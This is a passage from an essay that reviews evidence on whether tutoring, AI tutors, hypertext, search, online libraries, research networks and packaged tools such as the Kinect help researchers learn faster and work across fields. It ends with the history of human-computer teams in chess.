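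J. D. Fletcher and John Morrison (2014), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, evaluated the Digital Tutor in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*. They compared 12 new sailors who had spent 16 weeks with the tutor, 12 who had taken the Navy's usual 35-week course, and 12 fleet technicians who averaged about nine years' experience. In the troubleshooting exercises, the Digital Tutor's graduates solved 104 of the 140 problems they attempted (74 per cent). The experienced technicians solved 52 of 100, and graduates of the usual course solved 33 of 87 (38 per cent). The Digital Tutor's graduates also scored far higher on a written knowledge test.

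The comparison with the usual course is more useful than the one with experienced technicians, because both groups had just finished training. The Digital Tutor's graduates knew more after less than half the training time. A technician may spend most of nine years in the fleet resetting passwords and looking after one set of machines, while the tutor's graduates had just practised a wide range of faults. The experienced technicians would probably have caught up after a short refresher. The groups were also very small, and people were not randomly assigned to become experienced technicians.

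If a researcher's whole education could shrink as much as that Navy course, which went from 35 weeks to 16, the one-time gain would match about sixty years of teaching that improved by 1.3 per cent a year, the rate in the example based on Jones's model. A large part of that gain might well be possible in subjects that resemble network repair, where faults have known causes, the developers could create as many as they liked, and a sailor could see at once whether the machine worked again. Surgery, programming and much of undergraduate science are partly like this. Near the frontier, problems with known answers run out, and experts who could describe their methods to a software developer are scarce. The tutor also took years to build for one occupation, which was probably the main reason to doubt that other fields would get their own version. AI systems that can tutor in any subject have made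 this much less important.

### Starting earlier

Schools can also save able pupils time by letting them move ahead. *When Less Is More* (Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, 2013) studied mathematically gifted Americans who had scored in the top 1 per cent as young teenagers and were followed for 40 years. It matched 363 who had skipped a grade with 657 who had not but were otherwise similar on the available measures.

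The grade-skippers were more likely to earn advanced degrees and to publish research in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They earned their degrees and published their first papers earlier, and by the age of 50 they had more citations and more highly cited papers. The pattern was clear among men but weaker among women, who more often went into medicine or law. Tom Clynes reported in the *Nature* article *How to Raise a Genius* (2016) that the skippers were 60 per cent more likely to earn doctorates or patents.

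Unlike almost all other studies in this field, this one measured research output decades later. Matching cannot rule out that pupils who skip a grade are more ambitious or have parents who push harder, and this probably explains some of the difference. Skippers who started publishing earlier also had more time to collect citations by age 50. Still, missing a year of school does not seem to have harmed their research, which suggests that these pupils needed little of what that year taught.

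Skipping one grade would save a modest amount of time, about an eighth of the delay that Jones found in the careers of great innovators. Few pupils can do it, but those who can include many of the people most likely to reach the frontier of knowledge.

### What AI tutors have achieved

Chatbots built on large language models can explain almost any established subject. In *Learning is Augmentation*, the economist Chandar describes working through the syllabus of a Stanford deep learning course with the chatbot Claude, asking about every detail until he understood it. He judged that he had learned in a week what would usually have taken months. He argues that if this became normal, students might reach the frontier of a field without decades of study. His example is closer to the problem Jones described than most trials are, because he was an already educated adult entering a new technical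 field. But he did not test his learning against anyone else's, and people are poor judges of how much they have learned.

An experiment at Harvard came close to measuring Chandar's claim. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) described how the physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller gave 194 students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-run class where students worked through problems together. The researchers wrote the tutor's instructions for each lesson. According to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, the median score on the test afterwards was 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class. The median gain over what students already knew was more than twice as large with the tutor, and the median student spent 49 minutes on the tutor's lesson, compared with about 60 in class.

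That is roughly two and a half times as much learning per minute, which would be a large gain if it lasted. But the researchers tested students straight after each lesson, and Karpicke and Roediger's students had also performed equally well at the end of their session. Two introductory lessons cannot show whether a degree would take less than half as long.

AI tutors also do about as well as human ones. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. It found the gains from AI and human tutors equivalent, meaning that any difference was smaller than a quarter of an SD. In Britain, the company Eedi had human tutors check each message that a Google model drafted for 165 pupils. The 74's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) reported that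 these pupils solved 66.2 per cent of problems on later topics, against 60.7 per cent for pupils whose human tutors wrote the messages themselves. The tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts with few or no changes. Most people have never had a private tutor, so a cheap AI tutor that matches a human could help a great many of them, though it would not by itself take anyone further than a human tutor can.

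Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of a teaching method in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Researchers randomly chose half the classes in each school and grade to use the Gemini chatbot's Guided Learning feature, which leads pupils through a topic with questions. Their teachers were to use it in half of the lessons for eight weeks, with two pupils sharing each device. Teachers in the other classes had the same training but taught as usual.

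The classes using Gemini finished 0.26 SD ahead, and the true effect was probably between 0.03 and 0.49. Google equates this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. The figure is so large partly because pupils in those countries often learn very little in a year, with a typical year adding only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD by the same conversion. The trial shows that teachers with AI can improve a struggling school system, which matters for how many people ever get near the frontier of knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about how fast a good student can learn.

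The effect was about 0.2 SD larger for each SD by which a pupil started ahead of the average. A pupil who started one SD above average would have gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below would have gained about 0.06 SD. Google regards this as a problem to fix, because it wants its tools to help weaker pupils most. But it is mildly encouraging for the supply of researchers, who mostly come from the stronger group.

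In the largest positive trial in universities, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) invited instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their students, and gave them technical support (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). The trial included 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in statistics, data analysis and related subjects. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. The instructors built coaching agents, practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview, along with simpler tools for finding course material.

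Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 SD in a comparison of classes and by 0.32 SD in a comparison of students. For comparison, Li and colleagues cite a median of 0.10 SD in randomised trials in schools and an average of 0.47 SD for active learning in science courses, in which students solve problems in class instead of only listening to lectures. Recorded participation and course ratings did not change detectably. The trial was too small to show which designs worked. Few instructors repeated their course, so nobody knows whether the gain grows as instructors improve their tools. Many researchers need the subjects taught in these courses for their work. The students learned more in a term of the same length, but nobody has tested whether they could have covered the old syllabus in less time.

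Oreopoulos and Low's trial in Tennessee lasted longer, two school years, and took place in the kind of lesson most pupils get. It covered 18 middle schools where pupils behind in mathematics had a daily remedial session. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to practise on Khan Academy, a free learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but does not give answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, some of it on other practice software.

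The pupils assigned to Khan Academy gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, by the website's founder, Sal Khan, stresses the estimate of 0.14 SD for a pupil who took part throughout the second year, since pupils left the sessions as their results improved. Both figures are similar to what the website achieves without its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Pupils sent Khanmigo a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5 per cent of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, so the trial barely tested conversation with an AI tutor. It is good evidence for cheap practice software, which cost about $15 per pupil a year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring, and was tens of times cheaper per unit of learning.

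In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Jing Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 30 University of Maryland instructors either to offer a course-specific AI study assistant or to teach without one. Among sections of the same course, students with access had final grades 0.37 SD lower (4.12 points out of 100). Across all courses, their grades were 2.88 points lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

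Only about 15 per cent of students with access ever opened the assistant. If they had accounted for the whole 4.12 points, each would have lost about 28 points, which is hard to believe, so something else must have lowered the grades. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author, suggested in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable, leading students to use other chatbots. Students with access also used the course website less and went to fewer office hours. With only 30 instructors, though, chance differences in teaching or grading between sections may explain much of the result. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a tutor affects the students who use it, though it is better evidence that offering one can have unintended effects on a course.

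### Why the results differ

How much pupils used the tutors explains some of the spread. In Sierra Leone, teachers ran the sessions, and 69 per cent of pupils reached the 12 hours that Google had asked for. In Tennessee, the tutor was one click away and nearly every pupil tried it once, but it went mostly unused. Human tutors rarely have this problem because they notice when a pupil is stuck and speak first. Khan Academy has since changed Khanmigo so that it starts during practice without waiting for pupils to ask.

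Heavy use of AI can harm pupils' learning, as Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found in a 2023 experiment at high schools in Turkey. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes the experiment. Nearly a thousand pupils reviewed a topic with their teacher, then practised with ordinary ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, or without AI. They did this for four topics and took a test without AI after each. Pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Those with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems, but did no better or worse on the test.

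Guardrails therefore prevented the damage, but pupils learned no more than they did from practising alone. Practice scores were a misleading guide to learning, since the pupils who gained most in practice learned no more than the rest. Part of the difference between the two versions may be due to accuracy, because ChatGPT got only about half the problems right, while the hint-giving version had the correct solutions in its instructions. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but pupils could copy correct answers just as easily.

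Teachers can also hand over their work to AI. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial in which many of the same researchers gave an AI assistant to a random half of 193 teachers at a private school chain in Turkey. The teachers mostly used it to write notes, assignments and exams. Average results did not change, but pupils found the lessons less interesting, and exam scores fell among teachers whose pupils had lower marks to begin with. The cause is unclear because the researchers did not observe the lessons and teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools. If teachers get worse when they stop preparing their own material, AI could make teaching less efficient even in classrooms without tutoring.

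In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed 52 studies of learning with AI that could show cause and effect. Only these 52 of the 1,686 papers in the group's database qualified, and just 10 of them were about American schools, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Students generally learned more when they asked AI for explanations or practice problems than when it did their work for them, but neither use helped consistently. They often enjoyed learning with AI more even when they did not learn more.

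The difference is plausible because a student who asks for an explanation still has to think about the answer. But it comes from comparing many studies with different students and subjects, and it does not give a teacher a rule for choosing a tool. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tried to build the better kind of use into the software. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* tested AI help with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, in practice sessions that required them to master each skill before moving on. The gains a week later were marginal.

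Older summaries of the research are much more positive, but they deserve little weight. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reported an audit by Patrick O'Neill of Ivy Tech Community College. O'Neill examined 14 papers, each of which pooled earlier studies and found that AI helped pupils. All 14 failed basic standards. One had combined a study of primary-school physical education with a study of simulations for medical students, and a few included studies that did not use AI.

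### Is it still worth learning what AI can do?

A student may use AI to avoid learning because she is lazy or badly taught. She may also be making a reasonable calculation. Gao (2025), in *Artificial or Human Intelligence?*, an economist at MIT, put this into a simple model. Imagine problems spread evenly along a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. AI can attempt anything up to difficulty d and gets it right with probability p, but it cannot solve anything harder. A student who has learned up to level a can solve everything up to that level. If a is below d, the share of problems she can solve with AI's help is

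a + p × (d − a)

Until the learner reaches d, the level of AI's own knowledge, learning another 1 per cent of the scale adds only (1 − p) per cent to this total, where p is the chance that AI is right, because what she learns helps only when AI is wrong. Above d, each further 1 per cent adds a full 1 per cent. If AI is right 95 per cent of the time, learning adds one twentieth as much below d as above it.

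Students therefore split into two groups with nobody in between. To illustrate how large the gap can be, suppose that the effort of learning rises with the square of the level reached, and that AI can attempt the easier half of all problems and gets half of those right. A student who would have reached 0.66 without AI now stops at 0.33, while one who would have reached 0.67 still reaches it. If AI gets 90 per cent of those problems right, the dividing line rises to about 0.91. A student who would have stopped just short of that now reaches about 0.09, a tenth of the level without AI.

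This is a serious problem for intelligence amplification, because better AI reduces the immediate reward for learning the material that leads to the frontier. Gao's model also allows for the opposite effect, because AI can make learning easier. If it does so most for advanced material, more students go beyond what AI can do. A good AI tutor and a good AI problem-solver are usually the same program, so which effect is larger depends partly on how students use it.

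The model leaves out some important reasons to learn, including curiosity and the ability to ask better questions about a subject. It also assumes a sharp limit to what AI can solve, whereas real systems fail on some easy problems and succeed on some hard ones. Those failures make it more useful to know the easy material, because somebody has to spot them.

There is some direct evidence that students respond to the incentive. EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* describes an analysis of an American mathematics website after ChatGPT came out. Students started spending less time on problems written as text, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. Their supervised test results on text problems then got worse relative to those on graph problems. This difference within the same group of students makes other explanations, such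 as a general fall in effort, less likely. Playtech reported that at Maryland, nearly three quarters of requests to the assistant asked for answers, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 per cent asked for comments on work the student had already done.

Gao also considers students who overestimate AI's accuracy and therefore learn less than they would want to if they knew how accurate it really was. His remedy is to give some weight to work that students must do without AI. This fits several of the trials fairly well. Li and colleagues measured learning with exams that AI could not help with, and Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found gains among 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. Exams alone are not enough, though. The Turkish pupils also knew they would take a test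 without AI, and many did not realise that they were learning less.

Students may also use AI to get the same results with less effort. Christian Rojas, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, taught two sections of the same course and allowed AI, with training, in only one. Exam scores were the same in both. In CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds*, he said that AI had not helped students learn more but had helped them learn "more efficiently and confidently". If students did reach the same level in less time, they could reach the frontier of a field sooner, and a comparison of scores would not show this. Two sections with one instructor are not enough to establish that they did, and to reach the frontier sooner they would still have to spend the saved hours learning something else.

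Exams also stop at about the point where the burden of knowledge becomes heaviest. No one tests a researcher on an unfamiliar method she needs for her next paper, and if AI can apply the method for her, she can finish the paper without learning it. As with any packaged tool, she loses little by this unless she has to check the result or her next idea depends on understanding the method.

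## Have hypertext, search and online libraries eased the limits of specialisation?

Teaching helps people learn more, but the burden of knowledge would also get lighter if researchers could learn less in advance and look up what they needed, even in fields they had never studied. Vinge had high hopes for the internet partly for this reason, but the idea is older.

### The memex

In *As We May Think*, an essay for the *Atlantic Monthly*, Vannevar Bush (1945) complained of much the same problem that Jones later measured. Bush, an engineer who had coordinated the war work of some 6,000 American scientists, wrote that progress required more and more specialisation, while efforts to bridge disciplines became superficial. He said researchers had no time to grasp what thousands of others were finding, let alone remember it. He gave the example of Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, which were lost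 for a generation because Mendel's paper did not reach the few people who could have built on it.

Bush put much of the blame on filing. A library keeps each item in one place, under a letter or a number, and a reader has to go back to the index to find each new item. He thought the mind instead jumps from one thing to another by association, so he proposed the memex, a desk that would hold all of a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm and project them onto screens. A reader could press a key to link two items on the screens, and either would then call up the other. A chain of such links made a "trail", which its owner could annotate or copy for a friend. Bush expected encyclopedias to come with trails already in them, and a new profession of "trail blazers" to make more.

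His example was a man who wants to know why the short Turkish bow apparently beat the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history. When he sees that the elasticity of the materials mattered a great deal, he turns to physics textbooks and tables of constants, and adds a page of his own handwritten analysis.

The memex user in Bush's example moves from history to physics without leaving his desk, but he doesn't learn the physics from the memex. He already knows enough to write his page of analysis. Bush had complained that researchers could neither find the work that mattered to them nor take it in, and the memex only helps them find it.

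Nobody built a memex, but Engelbart read the essay as a young radar technician in the Philippines and later said it had inspired him. Ted Nelson coined the word "hypertext" and used it in a 1965 conference paper to mean writing too interconnected to present conveniently on paper. He planned for every link in his Project Xanadu to work in both directions, so that readers could see everything that referred to a passage, and for every quotation to stay connected to its original.

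The World Wide Web dropped most of this. A web link runs one way, and the linked page keeps no record of it. This made the Web easy to extend, because anyone could link to anything without permission, but a chemist cannot tell from her own page that a geologist has linked to it. Search engines and citation indexes partly make up for this by collecting links centrally.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

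A trail joins two things that somebody already suspects are related, but in 1986 Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for connections that nobody suspected, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". If one group of researchers publishes evidence that A changes B, and another publishes evidence that B affects C, the two findings together imply that A may affect C. If neither group reads the other's journals, that conclusion can go unnoticed for years, even though the evidence for it has been published.

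He found an example in medicine. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks, usually set off by cold, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut. He collected 34 articles linking the condition to thicker blood, platelets that clump together easily and vessels that narrow too readily. Another 25 articles reported that people who ate fish oil had thinner blood, less clumping and vessels that narrowed less. These were the opposite of the three changes seen in Raynaud's, but the two sets of articles hardly ever cited each other. He concluded that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which by his account nobody had proposed before.

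Researchers at Albany Medical College soon ran a trial, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was getting which. In a letter to an information science journal, Swanson quoted their conclusion that fish oil may improve patients' tolerance of cold and delay the spasms. Only patients whose Raynaud's did not come from another disease benefited, and fish oil has not become a standard treatment.

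The trial supports the hypothesis, but is weaker evidence that doctors needed an information scientist to find it. The Albany doctors justified their trial by the known effects of these fatty acids on blood vessels, so they may already have been close to the idea. His method could still have saved time, because he searched deliberately for a link that a specialist would find by luck.

Two years later he repeated the exercise with migraine. This time he listed the things that articles on migraine often mentioned, then looked for a substance that other articles connected to many of them. He found eleven indirect links between migraine and magnesium. Later trials gave some support to using magnesium to prevent attacks. He and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser turned the procedure into a program called Arrowsmith, which takes two sets of articles and lists the terms they share.

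Of all the ideas in this tradition, this one most clearly crosses fields. Swanson, who had trained as a physicist, connected two medical specialties without mastering either. But he could match them only because both used the same words for blood and platelets. An economist and an ecologist may work on the same mathematical problem under different names, and a search for shared terms would miss it. There is also no good count of how many links found by such searches led nowhere. If only one candidate in a thousand is worth a trial, an expert still has to reject the other 999, and Ashby thought intelligence consisted of this kind of selection.

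### What links cost the reader

Finding a text in another field is no use to someone who cannot follow it, and links can make a text harder to follow. The reader has to decide whether to click each one while holding the argument in mind. If a page of 300 words has ten links and each decision takes two seconds, she spends 20 seconds choosing and about 75 reading. Following the links causes more difficulty, because she then reads the material in an order that no author planned, and a page may depend on something in one she skipped.

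In 2001 David Miall and Teresa Dobson asked 70 people to read Elizabeth Bowen's short story "The Demon Lover", some as ordinary text and some with links added. The readers with links took longer, and three quarters of them reported difficulty following the story, compared with one in ten of the others. A short story is an unfavourable test of hypertext, since its author chose the order with care and nobody reads it to look something up.

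In 2007, Diana DeStefano and Jo-Anne LeFevre reviewed 38 experiments on reading hypertext. They concluded that the extra decisions and visual processing that hypertext requires generally made reading worse. Readers with little prior knowledge and limited working memory usually suffered most. Some novices benefited when the links followed a hierarchy that matched the structure of the subject. Showing readers each link's type and restricting which links they could follow also helped.

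This is a problem for Bush's hope, because a researcher entering a new field is a novice there, and so finds freely linked text hardest to use when she most wants its help. An expert can skip from page to page because she already knows how the subject is structured. An earlier review, by Andrew Dillon and Ralph Gabbard in 1998, found that hypertext's advantages were mostly limited to tasks that required searching through a lot of material or comparing parts of it. Most of these experiments date from before people grew up with the Web, and today's readers may waste less effort on links, but practice does not supply missing background knowledge. AI systems that read many pages and write a single explanation spare the reader from choosing what to read, but leave her with less idea of what they omitted.

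### Early networks between universities

Networks might also ease the limits of specialisation by helping researchers find and work with people who already know another field. BITNET offers a good test because universities joined it at different times, starting in May 1981. It carried email, files and mailing lists, but had nothing like the Web.

*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) studied 270 American universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. It compared every possible pair of universities in each year and found that two universities were about 40 per cent more likely to publish together once both had joined Bitnet, an early academic computer network. Nothing changed when only one of them had joined, and there was no rise in the years before a pair was connected, so it is unlikely that keen collaborators were simply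 the first to join. The absolute gain was small. An average pair had about one chance in 750 of publishing together in a given year, and the increase came to roughly seven more collaborating pairs for every 10,000 connected ones.

The gains were uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb ranked the universities by their earlier research funding and found that collaboration between the top third and the middle third rose by 133 per cent. The rise was largest for pairs in the same city, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University. The middle universities published more in these journals afterwards, while the top ones did not. Agrawal and Goldfarb attribute this to people dividing up the work. A leading laboratory could win the grants and run the expensive lasers, then send its data across town for others to analyse. Being close probably still helped because people come up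 with joint projects in person and then use email to carry them out.

If that is right, BITNET let researchers specialise further in parts of the same job, but it did not necessarily bring engineers together with biologists. The data also cover only one discipline. Agrawal and Goldfarb say they cannot tell whether research as a whole became more productive, because the seven journals published about as many papers as before and nobody recorded the effort that went into them.

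Patents are a better place to look for extra output. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, compared the areas around universities connected to BITNET with those around universities that joined later. After a university joined, inventors within 15 miles filed an extra 0.3 university patents a year per 100,000 residents. That is about a third of the average for connected universities, although a statistical method better suited to places with few patents puts the rise nearer 11 per cent. Company patents did not rise detectably, which is consistent with BITNET being the cause, since company inventors had no access to it.

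About three quarters of the extra patents came from teams, mostly teams with at least one new member. Teams were hardly any larger than before, so the network mainly changed who worked with whom. The effect came almost entirely from universities outside dense urban areas, where a suitable partner was less likely to live nearby. All of the increase was in patents that cited scientific papers or cited other patents that did, so inventors were turning published science into inventions more often.

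The average patent, though, attracted about 13 per cent fewer later citations after a university joined the network, and patents became more similar to existing ones. Wernsdorf and colleagues suggest that the additional patents were a little less novel than usual for science-based work. But many of them used words that were new to the region or to American patents, which is some evidence that ideas were spreading. On the whole, the network seems to have brought more people into research near the frontier and given them better partners, but finding a partner by email does not reduce what an inventor must learn for her own part of the work.

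### Patent libraries

Before the internet, inventors in most American states had to travel to read patents in full. The Patent Office kept a complete collection with search tools near Washington, and 20 libraries, mostly in the industrial Midwest and the East, held copies. Between 1975 and 1997 the office added collections at more libraries until every state had at least one. It used existing libraries, so the expansion was close to an experiment in adding one kind of information to places that already had books.

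Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared the area within 15 miles of each new patent library with areas around similar libraries in the same state that held government documents but no patent collection. Local patenting rose by 18 per cent in the five years after a library opened, or by between 8 and 20 per cent depending on the comparison group. The increase faded beyond commuting distance. An estimate based on patents around the libraries that opened later was similar, at about 13 per cent. Furman and colleagues concede that libraries applied for the collections, so an applicant who foresaw a local boom could have produced the same pattern, but the applicant would also have had to predict the right year and technologies.

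The field of technology matters because patents are more informative in some fields than in others. A chemical patent shows the exact molecule. In an earlier survey, inventors estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours of work in chemistry and three in electrical engineering. The library effect was also strongest in chemistry. It came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the region but that other American inventors had already used. Patents without such words did not increase significantly, so people were evidently picking up ideas from elsewhere.

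Furman and colleagues illustrate this with the antibiotic Zithromax, though in that case the reading took place at the Patent Office. Pfizer had been looking for a better relative of erythromycin since 1974. By 1980 it had tested more than 2,000 compounds and run eight human trials without much progress, and it was about to give up. Its chemists came across a patent from Pliva, a Yugoslav company, for a molecule with the properties they wanted. They changed the molecule slightly and applied for their own patent six months after Pliva's came out. The drug later sold as much as $2 billion a year.

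Pfizer's chemists drew on work from another country and in another language, but it was within their own specialty. They recognised the molecule because they had spent six years on similar ones, and a novice reading the same patent would not have. There is also some evidence of wider reading. In an earlier version of the study, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018) reported that inventors near the new libraries cited more technologically diverse patents. The same version found that the libraries' advantage disappeared once the internet arrived, presumably because inventors everywhere could then read the patents. A local gain that spreads to everybody raises the level of invention only once, as a single improvement in teaching does.

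### An experiment with Wikipedia

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested whether publicly available explanations change what scientists write. Doctoral students in chemistry first found that Wikipedia covered 93 per cent of the topics from advanced undergraduate courses but only 47 per cent of those from master's courses. They then wrote 43 new articles on missing graduate topics. In January 2015 the researchers published a random half of them on Wikipedia and withheld the rest.

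The uploaded articles averaged more than 4,400 views a month. To find out whether chemists were using them, Thompson and Hanley compared the wording of each article, uploaded or withheld, with that of papers in 50 chemistry journals over the following months. On a scale where identical texts score 100, the average pair scored about 1.5, since most chemistry papers have nothing to do with a given topic. Similarity to the withheld articles fell by 0.026 points as research topics changed, while similarity to the uploaded articles rose slightly, a difference of 0.033 points.

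That average is tiny, but nearly all of the effect came from the papers most similar to each article. Among the closest 4 per cent, there were about 7 per cent more papers than there would otherwise have been. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. They had paid the students $100 an article, so this is a very cheap way to spread knowledge.

Wikipedia's influence was stronger in the introductions of papers than in the methods sections, which suggests that chemists used it mainly to relate their work to other people's. Papers cited in the uploaded Wikipedia articles later received 91 per cent more citations than papers cited in the withheld ones, but that figure rests on only 107 papers, and one of the three statistical methods found no clear effect. Chemists in the richest countries responded most, perhaps because they could read the journals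 that the articles cited.

The most important finding for specialisation is that the articles mainly helped chemists who were already writing about nearly the same thing. Some of these chemists may have come from another branch of chemistry and needed an introduction, but the method cannot distinguish newcomers from established specialists. Papers that resembled the uploaded articles attracted neither more nor fewer citations than the others. Thompson and Hanley could conclude nothing from a parallel set of 45 articles on econometrics, the statistics of economics, because it drew so few readers. The chemistry articles had more than 30 times as many views.

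### Did online journals narrow science?

Online, a researcher can go straight to an article without leafing past others, as she had to in print. In a 2008 paper in *Science*, the sociologist James Evans argued that this efficiency narrowed what researchers cited. He combined a database of 34 million articles and their citations with records of when journals put their issues online. As more of a journal's back issues became available, researchers cited newer articles, fewer distinct articles and fewer journals. Evans thought that searching and following links took people quickly to the prevailing opinion, so they agreed sooner and ignored more.

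If he is right, search makes people faster within their own field but means they come across less work from other fields by chance. But Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault found that citations overall became less concentrated between 1900 and 2007, and that fewer papers went uncited. A group at Google, which runs the search engine Google Scholar, reported in 2014 that 36 per cent of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, a share that had grown by 28 per cent since 1990.

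These trends do not strictly refute Evans, who compared journals according to how much of them was online. Search could have narrowed citation while something else, such as longer reference lists, widened it by more. But his comparison has its own weakness, because publishers did not choose at random which journals to put online first. The economists Mark McCabe and Christopher Snyder showed how much this can matter. Researchers had previously credited online access with enormous increases in citations. When McCabe and Snyder allowed for the quality of the articles in their data on economics and business journals, those increases disappeared, leaving a gain of about 10 per cent for journals on the archive JSTOR and none for those on the publisher Elsevier's site.

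Evans later found a cause of narrowing that does not involve search. In a 2021 study, he and Johan Chu examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that publish more papers each year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and new papers are less likely to become widely cited. Chu and Evans suggest that people who cannot read everything rely on the works they all know. Bush complained about the mass of the record in 1945, and the problem persists despite search engines.

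None of these counts directly measures whether researchers now use more work from other disciplines. Alan Porter and Ismael Rafols measured this in six research fields between 1975 and 2005, a period that included both electronic databases and the Web. By 2005 the average article cited about 50 per cent more disciplines, but it also had about 50 per cent more references, and most of the additional ones were to work in neighbouring areas. When Porter and Rafols weighted the disciplines by how far apart they were, the range had grown by only about 5 per cent. Without better search tools the range might have shrunk, as the burden of knowledge would predict, so this small rise is compatible with a real benefit from them.

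### The Kinect

Tools can also contain knowledge, so that the user does not have to read it. In November 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a games accessory costing about $150 that tracks a player's movements with a depth camera. Within days hobbyists had worked out how to connect it to an ordinary computer. Laboratories could then use it in place of motion-sensing equipment that cost far more and usually needed a specialist to run.

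Florenta Teodoridis, in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, used this surprise to study how teams choose their members. Because nobody in research had planned the hack, changes in teams just afterwards probably came from the fall in cost. Teams had less need for specialists in motion sensing and brought in more specialists from other areas, usually through a generalist who knew several fields and could see what the sensor might do in each. Their work combined more distant areas of knowledge. Researchers who took up the Kinect also moved away from their earlier topics, and those new to motion sensing moved furthest.

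This is the best evidence in the group that a tool helped people to cross fields. Like other packaged tools, the Kinect reduced what a newcomer needed to know. A doctor who wanted to measure how patients walk no longer had to learn how to calibrate cameras, or persuade someone who already knew how to help. The teams still depended on specialists, but they could give the motion-sensing expert's place to somebody else. However, the Kinect was a single tool that solved a well-defined problem. Many of the things that a researcher lacks when she enters another field, such as a sense of which results to trust, cannot be packaged in this way.

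In *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, Teodoridis and Frank Nagle compared researchers of similar ability who had worked on a narrower or wider range of subjects before the Kinect came out. Those with the wider range were better at recognising what it offered and putting it to use. Nee and colleagues found little general benefit from breadth, so it may help mainly when somebody has to notice something useful that comes from outside. If the burden of knowledge keeps making researchers narrower, as Jones's model predicts, fewer of them will be well placed to notice the next useful tool, however cheap it is.

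## Does working with AI make people more capable, and can their understanding keep up?

The Kinect packaged one specialist's knowledge in a cheap device. An AI assistant does this for hundreds of fields, and users only have to describe what they want. AI assistants are therefore the strongest form of IA so far, as long as a person still chooses the task and judges the result. But they can increase what people produce without increasing what people understand, so the two need separate measurements. Chess has the longest record of human-computer teams, because players began testing them only five years after Vinge proposed them.

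### Human-computer teams in chess

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, met Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each had a computer beside him. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Both players could check for tactical blunders, which removed much of the advantage Kasparov had from calculating better.

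In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which any combination of people and machines could enter. Several grandmasters took part with strong computers, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers. They were good at knowing which program to trust in which kind of position. Kasparov later wrote that a weak player with a machine and a good method had beaten strong players with machines and a worse method. One tournament is limited evidence for that conclusion, but the result fits Ashby's idea of intelligence as selection, since the programs proposed moves and the amateurs chose between the programs.

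People contributed less as programs improved, because there were fewer positions that a program misjudged and a person judged correctly. At a freestyle event in 2017, a program playing alone finished ahead of every team. The partnership was therefore useful for less than twenty years, close to the fifteen that Licklider had allowed for human-computer symbiosis.

Teams of people and programs still compete in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and the international federation lets them use programs. The great majority of games in recent world championship finals have been draws. This may mean that people no longer add anything, but chess also limits how much better play can help. If neither side makes a mistake, the game is probably a draw, so a slightly stronger team can't show its advantage. Research has no such limit in sight, and scientists, unlike chess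 players, can choose a different problem.

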